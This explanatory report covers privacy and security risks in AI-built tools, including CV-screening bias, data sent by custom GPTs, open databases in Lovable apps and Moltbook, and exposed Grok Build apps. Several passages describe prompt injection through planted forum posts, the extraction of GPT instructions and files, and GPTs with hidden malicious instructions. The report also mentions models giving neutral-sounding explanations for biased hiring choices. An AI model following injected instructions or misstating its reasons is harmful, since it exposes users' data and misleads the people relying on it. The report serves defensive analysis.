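Removing names helps more. In Rozado's experiment, the models favoured neither sex when "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names and each label went equally often to men and women. The labels had to be balanced because several models slightly preferred Candidate A. But Rozado had told the language models that wrote the CVs to leave out gender cues, so the name was the only clue. Real CVs contain others, such as a women's football team or a history of maternity cover. In the Bocconi experiment, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) identified the intended gender of AI-written CVs with 81% accuracy, even after the researchers had removed direct references to gender.

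The manager also has to remove the names from every CV. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models gave lower scores to CVs with names than to identical ones without, while others gave higher scores. If he misses a few names, those applicants could score higher or lower as a result. He can also have the model score each CV separately, which avoids the order effect and, in Rozado's experiment, almost removed the gender gap. This won't always be enough, because Gao and colleagues found gaps even when candidates were judged one at a time.

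Karvonen and Marks got the most consistent results by changing the model itself. They found the patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and moved them to a neutral midpoint while the model processed the CVs. The remaining gaps between groups were usually below one percentage point and never above 2.5, even when the only clue to an applicant's group was a college. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which the provider of a commercial model has but the manager doesn't.

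These experiments tested models without anyone checking the shortlist, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether the manager's own review would catch unfairness. Reading the model's reasons probably won't help much, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions. Rereading the ten chosen CVs probably won't either, because the people the tool has treated unfairly are among the other 190. The manager might do better to rank 20 randomly chosen applications himself before he sees the tool's choices. He has biases of his own, and a sample that small won't reveal a gap of a few points, but he may find a strong applicant whom the tool passed over.

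## Custom GPTs: where the users' data goes

The job applicants in the garden centre example can't see how the manager's assistant ranks them or who receives their phone numbers and home addresses. The manager may not know who receives this data either. That depends largely on whether his assistant is connected to outside services.

Copilot agents are Microsoft's equivalent of custom GPTs and Google's Gems. The large studies of where users' data goes examined custom GPTs. Some organisations can keep custom GPTs until 11 February 2027, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

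Plugins are the successors to GPTs. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* gives the example of a builder who asks ChatGPT for a plugin that gathers progress reports from Slack and drafts a weekly update. OpenAI has also introduced workspace agents for teams. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, people choose which tools and data each agent can use and when it needs permission.

### One message, several recipients

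A custom GPT can connect to apps, which users link through their own accounts, or to actions, which the builder defines. Each action has a specification that lists the fields the outside service accepts, with a name and a short plain-language description for each.

Suppose the maths tutor's assistant can book lessons through a calendar company. A mother writes that her son Daniel has dyslexia, is upset about a fractions test and would like a lesson on Thursday at five. Her message first goes to OpenAI, whose model processes it along with the tutor's instructions and the action's specification. If the message calls for a booking, the model fills in the booking details from the conversation, and ChatGPT sends them to the calendar company. ChatGPT may ask the mother to approve this first, depending on how the assistant is set up. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that OpenAI does not audit or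 control what outside services do with the data.

How much the company learns depends on the fields in its specification. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) set up three small services that displayed whatever a GPT sent them. A weather service with a single location field received only the place the user had typed. A CV service with fields for contact details, salary and past jobs received whatever the model could find in the message to fill them. A third service, with a field for the "original text", received the entire message. If the calendar company's specification includes a field like that, the company learns about Daniel's dyslexia, which it doesn't need to book a lesson.

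The specification for the third service included an instruction to mask sensitive details such as names, but the model sent them anyway. The researchers had based this service on a real GPT, whose builder apparently expected the model or the platform to remove the names. Like "Never give the answer" in the tutor's instructions, an instruction to mask names doesn't prevent the model from sending them. The researchers tried only three services, by hand, and a newer model might comply more often, but a builder would still have to check what data the service receives.

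The tutor can't read the mother's message, because OpenAI does not show builders people's conversations with their GPTs. But if the tutor ran the booking service herself, she would receive everything the action sent to it. Employers may be able to see more, because OpenAI says that conversations with GPTs in Enterprise and Edu accounts are available through a compliance system. On free and personal paid plans, OpenAI may use conversations to train its models unless the user has opted out.

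An assistant with several actions can spread the data further, because the model handles all of them in the same context. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a recipe assistant called Healthy Chef. Its recipe action received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but an advertising action received the whole query, including health information.

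Users were unlikely to discover this. OpenAI required a privacy policy for each action but not for the GPT as a whole, and Wu and colleagues found that the interface did not show which actions a GPT contained. The mother would have to work out which services the tutor had connected before she could look for their policies.

### How much data GPTs could collect

In May 2024, Wu and colleagues downloaded the descriptions of 119,274 GPTs, mostly through independent directories because OpenAI offered no complete list. Only 4.6% had an action, so most had no direct way to send a user's details to a service the builder chose, although 92% could browse the web.

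The researchers found fields for 145 types of data across the GPTs' 4,592 actions, and about half of the actions collected five or more types. Nearly half of the GPTs with actions collected search queries, about a quarter collected web addresses, 6.5% collected email addresses, and 0.3% collected health information. One of the GPTs that collected health information was for questions about pneumonia. It required users to upload their X-rays and sent them to an outside service whose privacy policy the researchers could not open.

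Wu and colleagues also report that 9.1% of GPTs with actions collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. That is about 500 GPTs, or 0.4% of the whole collection. Most asked for API keys and few for passwords, but one task manager asked for the user's name and password.

Some builders probably did not know what they had connected. About 2% of GPTs with actions included an action called OpenAI Profile, an example from OpenAI's editor that served no purpose inside ChatGPT. A few still had a sample action for a pet shop. Wu and colleagues suspect that the builders left these in by accident, and take them as a sign that many builders were lay users.

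Carrillo and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 343,122 GPTs, partly from an existing dataset and partly from a directory they had copied in April 2024. Only 8,192 had an action, and the researchers could analyse 5,286 of those. Drawing on US guidance and EU data protection law, they classed about 35% of the 44,102 data fields as personal or sensitive.

That figure includes web addresses and the user's language, which are often harmless. Without those two categories, the share falls to about 23%. But a third of the personal fields could take in a whole message or conversation, so a user might reveal almost anything through them. Users had held more than 970,000 conversations with GPTs that had a field for CVs, though not all of these would have included a CV.

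Both studies relied mainly on the specifications, so they measured what GPTs were set up to collect, not what they sent in everyday use. Their data are also more than two years old, so the percentages may not apply to today's plugins. But a plugin can still pass on more data than a task requires if its builder requests it.

### Privacy policies that didn't match

Both teams used software to compare each GPT's fields with the relevant privacy policies. Wu and colleagues found that only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed the data they collected. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because their software tended to report too many mismatches. It sometimes failed to recognise that a policy covering "all user input" also covered search queries.

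Carrillo and colleagues looked only for personal data and assessed whole GPTs:

| What the privacy policy covered | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every type of personal data the GPT could send | 792 | 15% |
| Some types, or personal data in vague terms | 2,258 | 43% |
| None of the relevant types, or no usable policy | 2,004 | 38% |
| Not assessed because the policy was not in English | 232 | 4% |

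The 15% figure overstates disclosure. Of the 792 GPTs in the top row, 753 had no fields for personal data, so they had nothing to disclose. The other 39 could send personal data and disclosed all of it. They were about 1% of the more than 3,900 GPTs that could send any. Some of the rest had policies that described data collection in general terms, but Daniel's mother would not learn from such a policy that the calendar company receives her whole message.

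Some policy links had little to do with the GPT. Carrillo and colleagues found links to Google's privacy policy and to a Canadian government website, as well as hundreds of policies from automatic generators. Some of the policies Wu and colleagues downloaded were empty. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that the policies for 92 of 109 outside domains could be opened. One of the broken links was a placeholder address the builder had never replaced. OpenAI required a link but did not review what the policy contained, so a builder who didn't know what to write could paste in almost any address.

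### Uploaded files and instructions can leak

Builders can also expose their own data. Within days of OpenAI's launch of custom GPTs in November 2023, people discovered that users could obtain the files builders had uploaded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023). OpenAI then added a warning that conversations could include file contents and that users could download the files in some configurations.

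*When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) identified five ways information about uploaded files could leak, from details such as a file's type and size to its contents. Users have also recovered builders' written instructions, and *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined this risk in a sample of 10,000 GPTs.

A builder can't easily tell whether the files uploaded to a GPT are safe. In *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a builder with proprietary data in a GPT found that its files could be opened. The builder had tested this only from the account that created the GPT, so it was unclear whether users could open them too.

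The safest assumption is that anyone who can use an assistant can read its instructions and files. For the tutor, the only risk may be that a clever pupil gets the marking scheme. The garden centre manager risks more, because he gave his assistant the CVs of three successful employees as examples. If he uploaded them as reference files and shared the assistant with other branches, colleagues there might be able to get those employees' home addresses. Telling the assistant to keep the files secret would not reliably prevent this. He could replace the CVs with a short description of what made the three employees good at the job. He should do this before turning the GPT into a plugin, since OpenAI's migration process can carry over its files.

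### What the store checks

When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, it said in *Introducing the GPT Store* that the review process included human and automated checks. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. OpenAI may automatically check a GPT against its policies before the builder can share it widely. Each public action needs a valid link to a privacy policy, and builders may have to verify their name or website. If OpenAI blocks a GPT, the builder can change it or, in some cases, appeal.

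These checks let through GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules, including the ones that asked for passwords. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier cases in which OpenAI removed GPTs only after someone publicized them. Some builders meant to do harm. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes GPTracker, an automated system that collected more than 750,000 GPTs over eight months and talked to many of them. It found GPTs with hidden malicious instructions and others that directed users to phishing sites.

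Most GPTs had too few users for warnings from other users to make up for weak review. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined the store's medical GPTs, which could do serious damage if they were bad. About 86% had fewer than 100 conversations, and 91% had no ratings.

OpenAI's rules for plugins address many of these problems, although OpenAI does not say that the studies prompted them. Under its *Plugin guidelines*, a privacy policy must at least explain which categories of personal data the plugin collects, why, who receives the data and how long they are kept. Plugins may not collect passwords, API keys or protected health information, request the full conversation history, or show adverts. OpenAI had, however, dropped its restrictions on adverts in custom GPTs by the time of Wu and colleagues' study.

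A ban alone may not change much, since OpenAI had already prohibited GPTs from collecting passwords. But the review process has become more demanding. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, publishers must verify their identity, and a plugin that connects to an outside service must go through a review team. The publisher supplies five test cases where the plugin should work and three where it should refuse or do nothing. After publication, OpenAI scans the connected service every day and holds back changes that its automated checks flag.

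These scans could catch a calendar plugin that starts requesting whole conversations, but they would not show whether the calendar company sells the booking data it already receives. An "OpenAI Verified" badge doesn't show that either. OpenAI awards it for quality, reliability and usefulness, and tells organisations that it does not replace their own privacy and security reviews.

The guidelines also cover only plugins in OpenAI's public directory. If the garden centre manager shares his CV plugin only with colleagues, OpenAI advises him to review and test it first. The administrators of the company's account control whether he may share it, but in a small company he may be the administrator too.

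## Open databases: Lovable apps and Moltbook

An action in a custom GPT sends data to a service the builder chose, but a generated app with faulty access rules gives its records to anyone who sends the right request. The builder may never learn who received them.

Suppose the garden centre manager asks Lovable for a website where customers can order plants and follow their deliveries. Lovable's coding agent builds the pages and a database table, which soon has three customers in it:

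| Row | Customer | Email | Delivery note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amira | amira@example.com | Leave with the neighbour at number 12 |
| 2 | Ben | ben@example.com | Side gate code is 4471 |
| 3 | Chloe | chloe@example.com | Away until 20 June |

The manager never asked for this table. Many Lovable apps store their data with Supabase, a database hosting company. In a customer story about Lovable, Supabase says that people describe an idea, and Lovable decides what the app needs and builds the tables.

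### What a stranger can read

On many websites, the browser sends requests only to the site's server, and code on the server queries the database. In Lovable apps that use Supabase, the page in the visitor's browser often queries the database directly. When Ben logs in, the page requests his rows and sends a key that identifies the garden centre's database and a login token that identifies him.

Any visitor can copy the Supabase key from the page's code. Exposing a language model's key this way would be a serious mistake, but Supabase designs this key to be public. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, compares it to a project identifier. The key is safe to publish as long as the database restricts which rows each request can access.

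A stranger can open the browser's developer tools, which list the requests a page sends, copy one and edit it to request every row. Row-level security, the database's rules for who can access each record, determines which rows the stranger gets.

If row-level security is off, the stranger gets all three rows, including Ben's gate code and the dates when Chloe's house is empty. A rule that is too broad can have the same result. "Anyone may read" blocks nobody, and "Anyone who has logged in may read" blocks a stranger only until they sign up as a customer, which takes a minute.

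A correct rule compares the owner of each row with the person making the request. For a table of user profiles, Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives the example `user_id = auth.uid()`, where `user_id` is the owner's ID stored in the row and `auth.uid()` is the ID from the login token. Under this rule, Ben's request returns row 2. A stranger without a login has no ID to match and gets an empty list.

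| Rule on the table | What Ben sees on the page | What a stranger gets without logging in | What a stranger gets after signing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ben's row | All three rows | All three rows |
| Anyone may read | Ben's row | All three rows | All three rows |
| Anyone logged in may read | Ben's row | Nothing | All three rows |
| Only the row's owner may read | Ben's row | Nothing | Nothing |

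Ben sees the same thing in all four cases because the page requests only his row. The manager could log in as Ben and click every button without learning which rule is in place, or whether there is one.

He would notice the opposite mistake. If the agent turns row-level security on but writes no rule, the database returns no rows and Ben's orders vanish from the page. When the manager complains that customers can't see their orders, the agent might fix the page by letting anyone read the table. Testing by eye therefore tends to loosen access rules, since only a rule that is too strict produces a visible fault.

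Databases also need separate rules for reading and writing. Anyone should be able to read a list of plants for sale, but a stranger should not be able to change the prices.

### The 2025 scan and the dispute over responsibility

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He changed one of the page's requests and got the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer writes in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that Lovable first denied on X that there was a problem, then deleted its posts and the site. Linkable later came back with a $2 fee.

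Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. They got the list by manipulating a request on the showcase site, which had no row-level security either. Their script opened each project's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services and resent them, asking for all the data. It found inadequate protection at 303 addresses across 170 projects (10.3% of those checked). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

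The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it probably missed some leaks. It may also have counted a few tables that were open on purpose, since a request for all of a table's contents also succeeds when the table is meant to be public, such as a list of products. Apps in a showcase may also be more polished than most. The 10.3% is good evidence that the fault was common, but not an estimate for all Lovable apps.

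Palmer and Low reported their findings to Lovable on 21 March, and Lovable confirmed receipt three days later. On 14 April an engineer at the data company Palantir publicly described the same weakness after extracting people's debts, home addresses and API keys. Lovable released a security scan on 24 April. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had some rule, not whether the rule was right. It would have warned the garden centre manager about a table with no rule, but passed a table whose rule let anyone read it.

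In late May, Palmer tested Linkable again. Row-level security now seemed to work for logged-in visitors, but when Palmer removed the login token from a request, the database returned everything. It also accepted a new record that Palmer had marked as paid, so a stranger could have skipped the fee.

Palmer published the findings on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757. A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, usually about a particular product. This one is about Lovable because the same fault kept appearing in the sites it generated. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The entry also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

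This objection has some merit. Only the manager knows who should be able to read a delivery note, and he chose to run a shop that collects them. A web hosting company also isn't usually responsible for mistakes in its customers' code. But those customers wrote the code or hired someone to write it, whereas Lovable's own agent creates the manager's table and its rules.

In Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, argued that "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs". Masad had a commercial interest in saying so, but Linkable is better evidence of this. According to Palmer, a Lovable employee was actively maintaining the site, and it was still open two months after the first report. A garden centre manager is unlikely to do better, and ticking a box to accept responsibility doesn't help him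 find the fault.

The argument came up again when the security researcher Taimur Khan examined an education app from Lovable's showcase. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, the app exposed more than 18,000 user records, including those of teachers and students. Faulty access controls let anyone delete accounts and send bulk emails. Lovable's answer, according to TechRadar's headline, was that users should take more care.

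### What the scans can catch

*Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the two security scans that Lovable now has. The quick scan, which checks for problems such as missing access rules, runs automatically when a builder publishes an app. The deep scan is more thorough, but the builder has to start it from the security page. Lovable warns that the scans do not guarantee complete security.

The quick scan helps most with the first row of the table above, where there is no rule. A rule that is too broad is harder to judge automatically, because the right level of access depends on what the manager intended. "Anyone may read" is correct for the garden centre's opening hours but wrong for its gate codes. A good scanner could guess from a column name such as "email" that the data should be private. It would have more trouble with a column called "notes", which may hold planting tips or a customer's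 medical history.

The manager can get better evidence by testing the app as a stranger would. Cornelißen recommends using an account that should have no rights. The test has to send requests straight to the database, because the page would hide other customers' rows even if the database would return them. The manager can't write those requests himself, but he could tell the coding agent to log in as Ben and try to fetch Amira's and Chloe's rows without using the page, then try again logged out, and then repeat both tests with attempts to change a row. He should ask to see what the database returned, because the agent may have written the faulty rule. Supabase's dashboard also has a Security Advisor that lists open tables, but a manager who doesn't know he has a database won't look for it.

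### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, programs that read and post autonomously for their owners. It became famous within days at the end of January 2026, and Andrej Karpathy was among its admirers. Its founder had announced on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", but also mentioned having a vision for the technical architecture, so the founder was probably not a complete beginner. Even so, the AI-written code had the same fault as the Lovable apps.

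Researchers at Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found the Supabase key in the page's code. They used it to request the names and API tokens of three agents, and the database returned the tokens. If row-level security had been on, it would have returned an empty list or an error. The researchers then used error messages and queries about the database's structure to map the remaining tables, and found about 4.75 million exposed records.

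An API token works like a password for a program. Moltbook gave each agent a token, which the agent sent with each post. The database stored the tokens next to the agents' names, so anyone who could read the table could copy any agent's token and use it to post and send private messages as that agent.

Write access let a stranger impersonate an agent without a token, by editing a post the agent had already published. Wiz successfully did this to a live post. Many of the readers were also agents, which made the flaw more dangerous than it would be on an ordinary forum. An attacker could attempt prompt injection by putting instructions into a popular post in the hope that other agents would follow them. If one of those agents could read its owner's email, the harm could spread beyond Moltbook. Wiz showed that such an attack was possible but did not show that anyone had carried one out.

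The best-known figure from the Moltbook incident, 1.5 million exposed API tokens, is a count of registered agents. Anyone could register as many agents as they liked with a short program. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners who could have lost control of an account, or roughly one for every 88 agents.

Wiz also found 35,000 email addresses. Most probably belonged to people who had signed up for early access to another Moltbook product, since a table of those sign-ups held 29,631 addresses. The database also contained 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included API keys for OpenAI. The leak could therefore have led to charges on the key owners' accounts at OpenAI, a company unconnected to Moltbook.

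Fortune (2026) stressed that the database was open to anyone on the internet, not only logged-in users. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same fault independently, possibly before Wiz did.

The repair took a little over three hours from first contact. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the fault 18 minutes later. The team had secured three tables by 23:29 and another four by 00:13. Wiz then discovered that strangers could still edit posts, and the team blocked this at 00:44. Six minutes later Wiz found three more open tables, including the one with the waiting list. The team closed the last of them at 01:00.

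Wiz traces all this to a single configuration setting. But row-level security has to be set for each table, and each round of repairs covered only the tables that somebody had thought of. Experienced researchers told Moltbook's team, for free, what was still open. The maker of a little-known app is unlikely to get that kind of help.

### What the Crissy Field study counted

In November 2026 the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the German business newspaper Handelsblatt published a much larger study of Lovable apps. Cornelißen gives its main figures. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase. When the researchers opened the sites without logging in, 24,664 sent database records to the browser.

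That last number shows how many apps make at least one table public, and many of them should. A public website has to send visitors some data. If the garden centre keeps its plants and prices in a database, the page must fetch them before anyone logs in. The same is true of a restaurant's menu or a list of blog posts. The number is easy to misread when it is reported as 24,664 apps with open databases, as it was in MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026).

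The researchers then used the same public key to send read-only requests. They found email addresses in 10,560 tables on 7,403 of the 24,664 sites (30%). This is closer to a count of leaks, because builders seldom want to publish their customers' addresses. Crissy Field cautions that 30% is not a confirmed leak rate, since some of the addresses were public contact details or test data.

Some secondary reports give a figure of about 4,000 leaking apps. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, explains that it came from a classifier that sorted the apps by how sensitive their data looked. The researchers counted an app if the classifier was at least 85% confident. Ganglani describes the result as 15.9% of all the Lovable apps that used Supabase, but 15.9% of those 34,545 apps would be about 5,500. The researchers almost certainly meant 15.9% of the 24,664 apps that sent records without a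 login, which is about 3,900.

| Number of apps | What they have in common | What the number shows |
|---|---|---|
| 159,041 | Lovable projects in the web archive | The size of the sample |
| 34,545 | Used Supabase | How many apps the researchers could test |
| 24,664 | Sent records without a login | Some public data, often by design |
| 7,403 | Had email addresses in the records | Possible leaks, mixed with contact details and test data |
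| About 4,000 | A classifier flagged the data as sensitive | Probable leaks, not confirmed one by one |

The figure of 4,000 is probably the most useful estimate of how many apps had a serious problem, but it depends on how accurate the classifier was. The 85% threshold refers to its confidence score, which may be too high or too low. Only a manual check of a sample of the flagged apps could show how often the classifier was right.

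The individual finds are less open to doubt. According to Cornelißen, the researchers could read more than 80,000 profiles from a forum, over 200,000 chat messages and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. They also found over 1,000 records with passport numbers. Ganglani mentions passport scans, which would be worse because a scan is more useful to a fraudster than a number. The passports and private messages came from particular apps, though Ganglani's summary could suggest that all 4,000 apps exposed them. Most will have held less sensitive data.

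The true total could be higher because the researchers did not download whole databases and counted only the records they retrieved. They also left out apps that use Lovable's built-in database. However, Crissy Field sells security checks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The projects in Common Crawl are also not a representative sample of Lovable apps.

Cornelißen concludes that the situation has changed little since earlier studies. That may be true, but the two Lovable scans can't establish it. Palmer and Low found problems in 10.3% of the apps in a showcase. The 4,000 affected apps in the new study are about 2.5% of all the projects in its sample, or about 11% of those that used Supabase. Compared with the 10.3% figure, the 2.5% share suggests a large improvement and the 11% share suggests none, but the methods were too different for either comparison to mean much.

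### Lovable's answer

Handelsblatt received the first tips in August 2026 and confronted Lovable with them. It reported that data thieves could have been exploiting the weakness for at least a year. Lovable replied that the problem affects the whole industry. Lovable still tells users in its documentation that they must make sure an app is secure enough for its purpose.

The first part of the reply is largely right. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* summarises a September 2026 study by the security company UpGuard, which covered about 300,000 websites that used Supabase, whatever tool they were built with. The researchers asked each database for a table named "users". They found 16,326 databases (about 5% of the websites) with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of those (about 3% of the websites) contained personal data. A table of users is much less likely to be public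 on purpose than a table chosen at random, so this test should produce fewer false alarms than counting every site that sends records. But it could miss the garden centre, where the table might be called "customers".

Each platform could reduce a fault even if it is common across the industry. Supabase has since changed a default setting. According to Abbi Labs, since 30 October 2026 browsers can't reach a new table unless somebody opens it to them. If the coding agent doesn't set up access, the manager now gets a page with no orders instead of a working page that leaks data, so he will notice the problem and ask for a repair. The agent may still open the table too widely when fixing it, and tables that existed before the change keep their old settings. The Crissy Field sample ended in September, so the study can't show whether the new default helps.

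A warning from Lovable does not protect customers if the builder ignores it or has forgotten that the app exists. The company could suspend apps whose owners do not fix serious faults. It would then have to decide which open tables count as serious faults, and a mistake could close a small shop for days because its contact page lists an email address.

Suspension may also fail to stop the leak. If the garden centre's website goes offline but its database stays online at Supabase, a stranger who has already copied the key can keep sending requests. Somebody also has to correct the database's rules or shut it down. Lovable could do either more easily for apps that use its built-in database.

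### The April 2026 exposure

In all these cases, the faulty rules belonged to individual apps. In April 2026, however, a fault in Lovable's own systems exposed projects' code and the conversations in which builders had described what they wanted. The OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that thousands of projects were affected and that the exposed data included customer records.

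According to BeyondMachines' *Lovable AI platform exposed thousands of projects via BOLA vulnerability*, Lovable was reorganising its permissions in February when it accidentally restored access to the chats and code of projects that builders had earlier marked as public. BOLA stands for broken object-level authorization, in which a service fails to check whether a visitor may see the item they request. This is much the same mistake as a missing row-level rule, but this time Lovable's own engineers made it.

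HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws for Lovable, reportedly closed a researcher's report at first because it thought the exposure was intended. Lovable also initially denied a breach and described the access as intentional. The OECD entry attributes the exposure to unclear documentation as well as faulty permissions. A builder who marks a project as public may well want to let anyone use the finished app without letting them read how it was made.

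The garden centre manager might have pasted a real customer list into the chat to show the agent what he wanted, and that list would then be in the project's history even if he never put it in the app. Some of the exposed code also contained login details for Supabase databases. If these were only public keys, correct row-level rules would still have protected the data. But Supabase also issues secret keys that bypass those rules, and a stranger who found one in the code could have read every row. The manager could not have prevented Lovable's mistake, but he could have replaced the secret key afterwards if he knew his code contained one.

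## Apps published without a login: the Red Access and Grok Build findings

A stranger had to copy and edit one of the page's requests to read the garden centre's customer records. Some generated apps show private data on the page itself, so anyone with the address can read it without that step.

Suppose the garden centre manager now describes a staff rota to Grok, the AI assistant made by SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Its app builder, Grok Build, produces a page with everyone's shifts, mobile numbers and reasons for absence. He clicks Publish and pastes the link into the staff group chat. He thinks the rota is private because he hasn't given the link to anyone else.

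### Public, unlisted and private

A private app checks who a visitor is before it sends any data, and turns away anyone the owner has not invited. An unlisted app, such as the manager's rota, opens for anyone who has the address, and the owner relies on strangers not having it. A public app also opens for everyone, but its owner wants strangers to find it.

*Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), a launch post from SpaceXAI, as the company was called in August, lists the choices for who can see an app as "just you, anyone with the link, or the whole internet". A stranger who has the address can open the page under either of the last two settings, although "anyone with the link" sounds safer than "the whole internet".

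Strangers can find the app's address through a search engine. Google and Bing run crawlers, programs that follow links and add the pages they find to an index. If an employee posts the rota's link on a public page, a crawler can follow it, and a search for a colleague's name may then bring up her phone number. The owner can ask search engines not to list a page, but the page still opens for anyone who has the address.

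Strangers can find an app's link even if nobody posts it. When an employee opens the rota, her phone looks up its domain name (say, quiet-maple-river-desk.grok.me) in the domain name system, or DNS, which translates names into network addresses. Passive DNS services record such lookups. Anyone with an account can search these records for patterns, such as names ending in grok.me, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026).

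Grok suggests four random words as each app's name, which makes guessing impractical but doesn't help if a stranger can look the name up. If Grok drew the words from a list of 2,000, there would be 16 trillion combinations. With 20,000 such apps online, a guesser would need about 800 million attempts to find one.

Meta had the same problem a few weeks before the Grok findings. *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared conversations with Meta's assistant Muse in passive DNS records. Some of the conversations were sensitive, and Meta suspended sharing.

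A platform can avoid this leak by putting the random words after the slash in the address, because DNS handles only the part before it. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that people can still forward such a link and search engines can index it. To protect the rota, the manager needs a setting that blocks uninvited visitors even when they have the full address.

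### What Red Access found with a search engine

Red Access, an Israeli security company, came across exposed apps while researching "shadow AI", employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, for its customers. It looked at Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. These platforms host apps on their own domains by default, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms. They found thousands of apps almost immediately, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site summarising WIRED's account of the study.

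The two best-known accounts of the study, both from May 2026, give different numbers. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports 380,000 publicly accessible assets, about 5,000 of them with sensitive corporate data. WIRED reported more than 5,000 apps with almost no security, close to 2,000 of which seemed to expose private data. The Hacker News' later article *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) gives all three figures.

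| Account | Everything found | Narrower group | Narrowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 380,000 public assets | About 5,000 with sensitive corporate data | Not given |
| WIRED, as summarised by PPC Land | Not given | More than 5,000 apps with almost no security | Close to 2,000 that seemed to expose private data |
| The Hacker News | More than 380,000 public assets | Roughly 5,000 that looked corporate | More than 2,000 with sensitive data |

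The simplest explanation is that Red Access found 380,000 assets, judged that about 5,000 belonged to companies, and found sensitive data in about 2,000 of those. Axios seems to have applied the word "sensitive" to all 5,000 that looked corporate. The OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, also reports more than 5,000 apps exposing sensitive data. The 380,000 assets were not all apps, since Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) describes them as "applications and other assets".

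The figure of 2,000 out of 380,000 (about 0.5%) doesn't measure the share of builders who make this mistake. The search missed apps on builders' own domains, and Red Access thinks thousands more of those probably have the same problem. The search also missed private apps, so the study can't show how many builders chose the right setting.

It was also hard to tell whether the data were real. Joel Margolis, a security researcher not involved in the study, pointed out that an app may contain placeholder or test data. WIRED could not be certain about the apps it looked at, and Base44's owner, Wix, said two of them appeared to be test sites or to contain AI-generated data. Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that they had exposed data. This is good evidence for those apps but little evidence about the other 1,900 or so.

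Axios checked several apps itself, including one that listed a health company's active clinical trials across the UK and another that held a British cabinet supplier's full customer service conversations. Red Access also described a hospital app that held summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and an app that held conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. A few apps would have let a visitor become an administrator and remove the existing administrators.

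The platforms had trouble checking the findings. Lovable and Base44 said Red Access had not given them the apps' addresses, and Replit said Red Access gave it only 24 hours' notice before going to the press. Without the addresses, a platform can't identify which apps to close, though Red Access may have wanted to protect its findings.

### The 35,578 open Grok apps

In November 2026, another security company, Claroc, published a study of a single platform. It collected 43,601 names under grok.me from passive DNS and other sources, and tried 43,551 addresses. Of these, 37,571 led to live apps. Claroc loaded each app's first page once without signing in. The page opened for 35,578 apps (94.7%), and the other 1,993 returned a login-required error.

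Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages, whose makers probably wanted visitors. Claroc estimated that about one in ten contained internal or sensitive information and that about 2% held high- or critical-severity material. It also estimated that 650 to 800 apps held private data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Grok Build*, says Claroc extrapolated that figure from a sample. Two per cent of 35,578 is about 710, so the 2% and the 650 to 800 may largely describe the same apps.

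The true share of published Grok apps that are open is probably lower than 94.7%. An app that only its owner can use gets few visits, and therefore few DNS lookups, so it is less likely to appear in the records. Some of the 35,578 apps may also have had their own working login behind the first page. However, checking only the first page would miss private data further inside an app.

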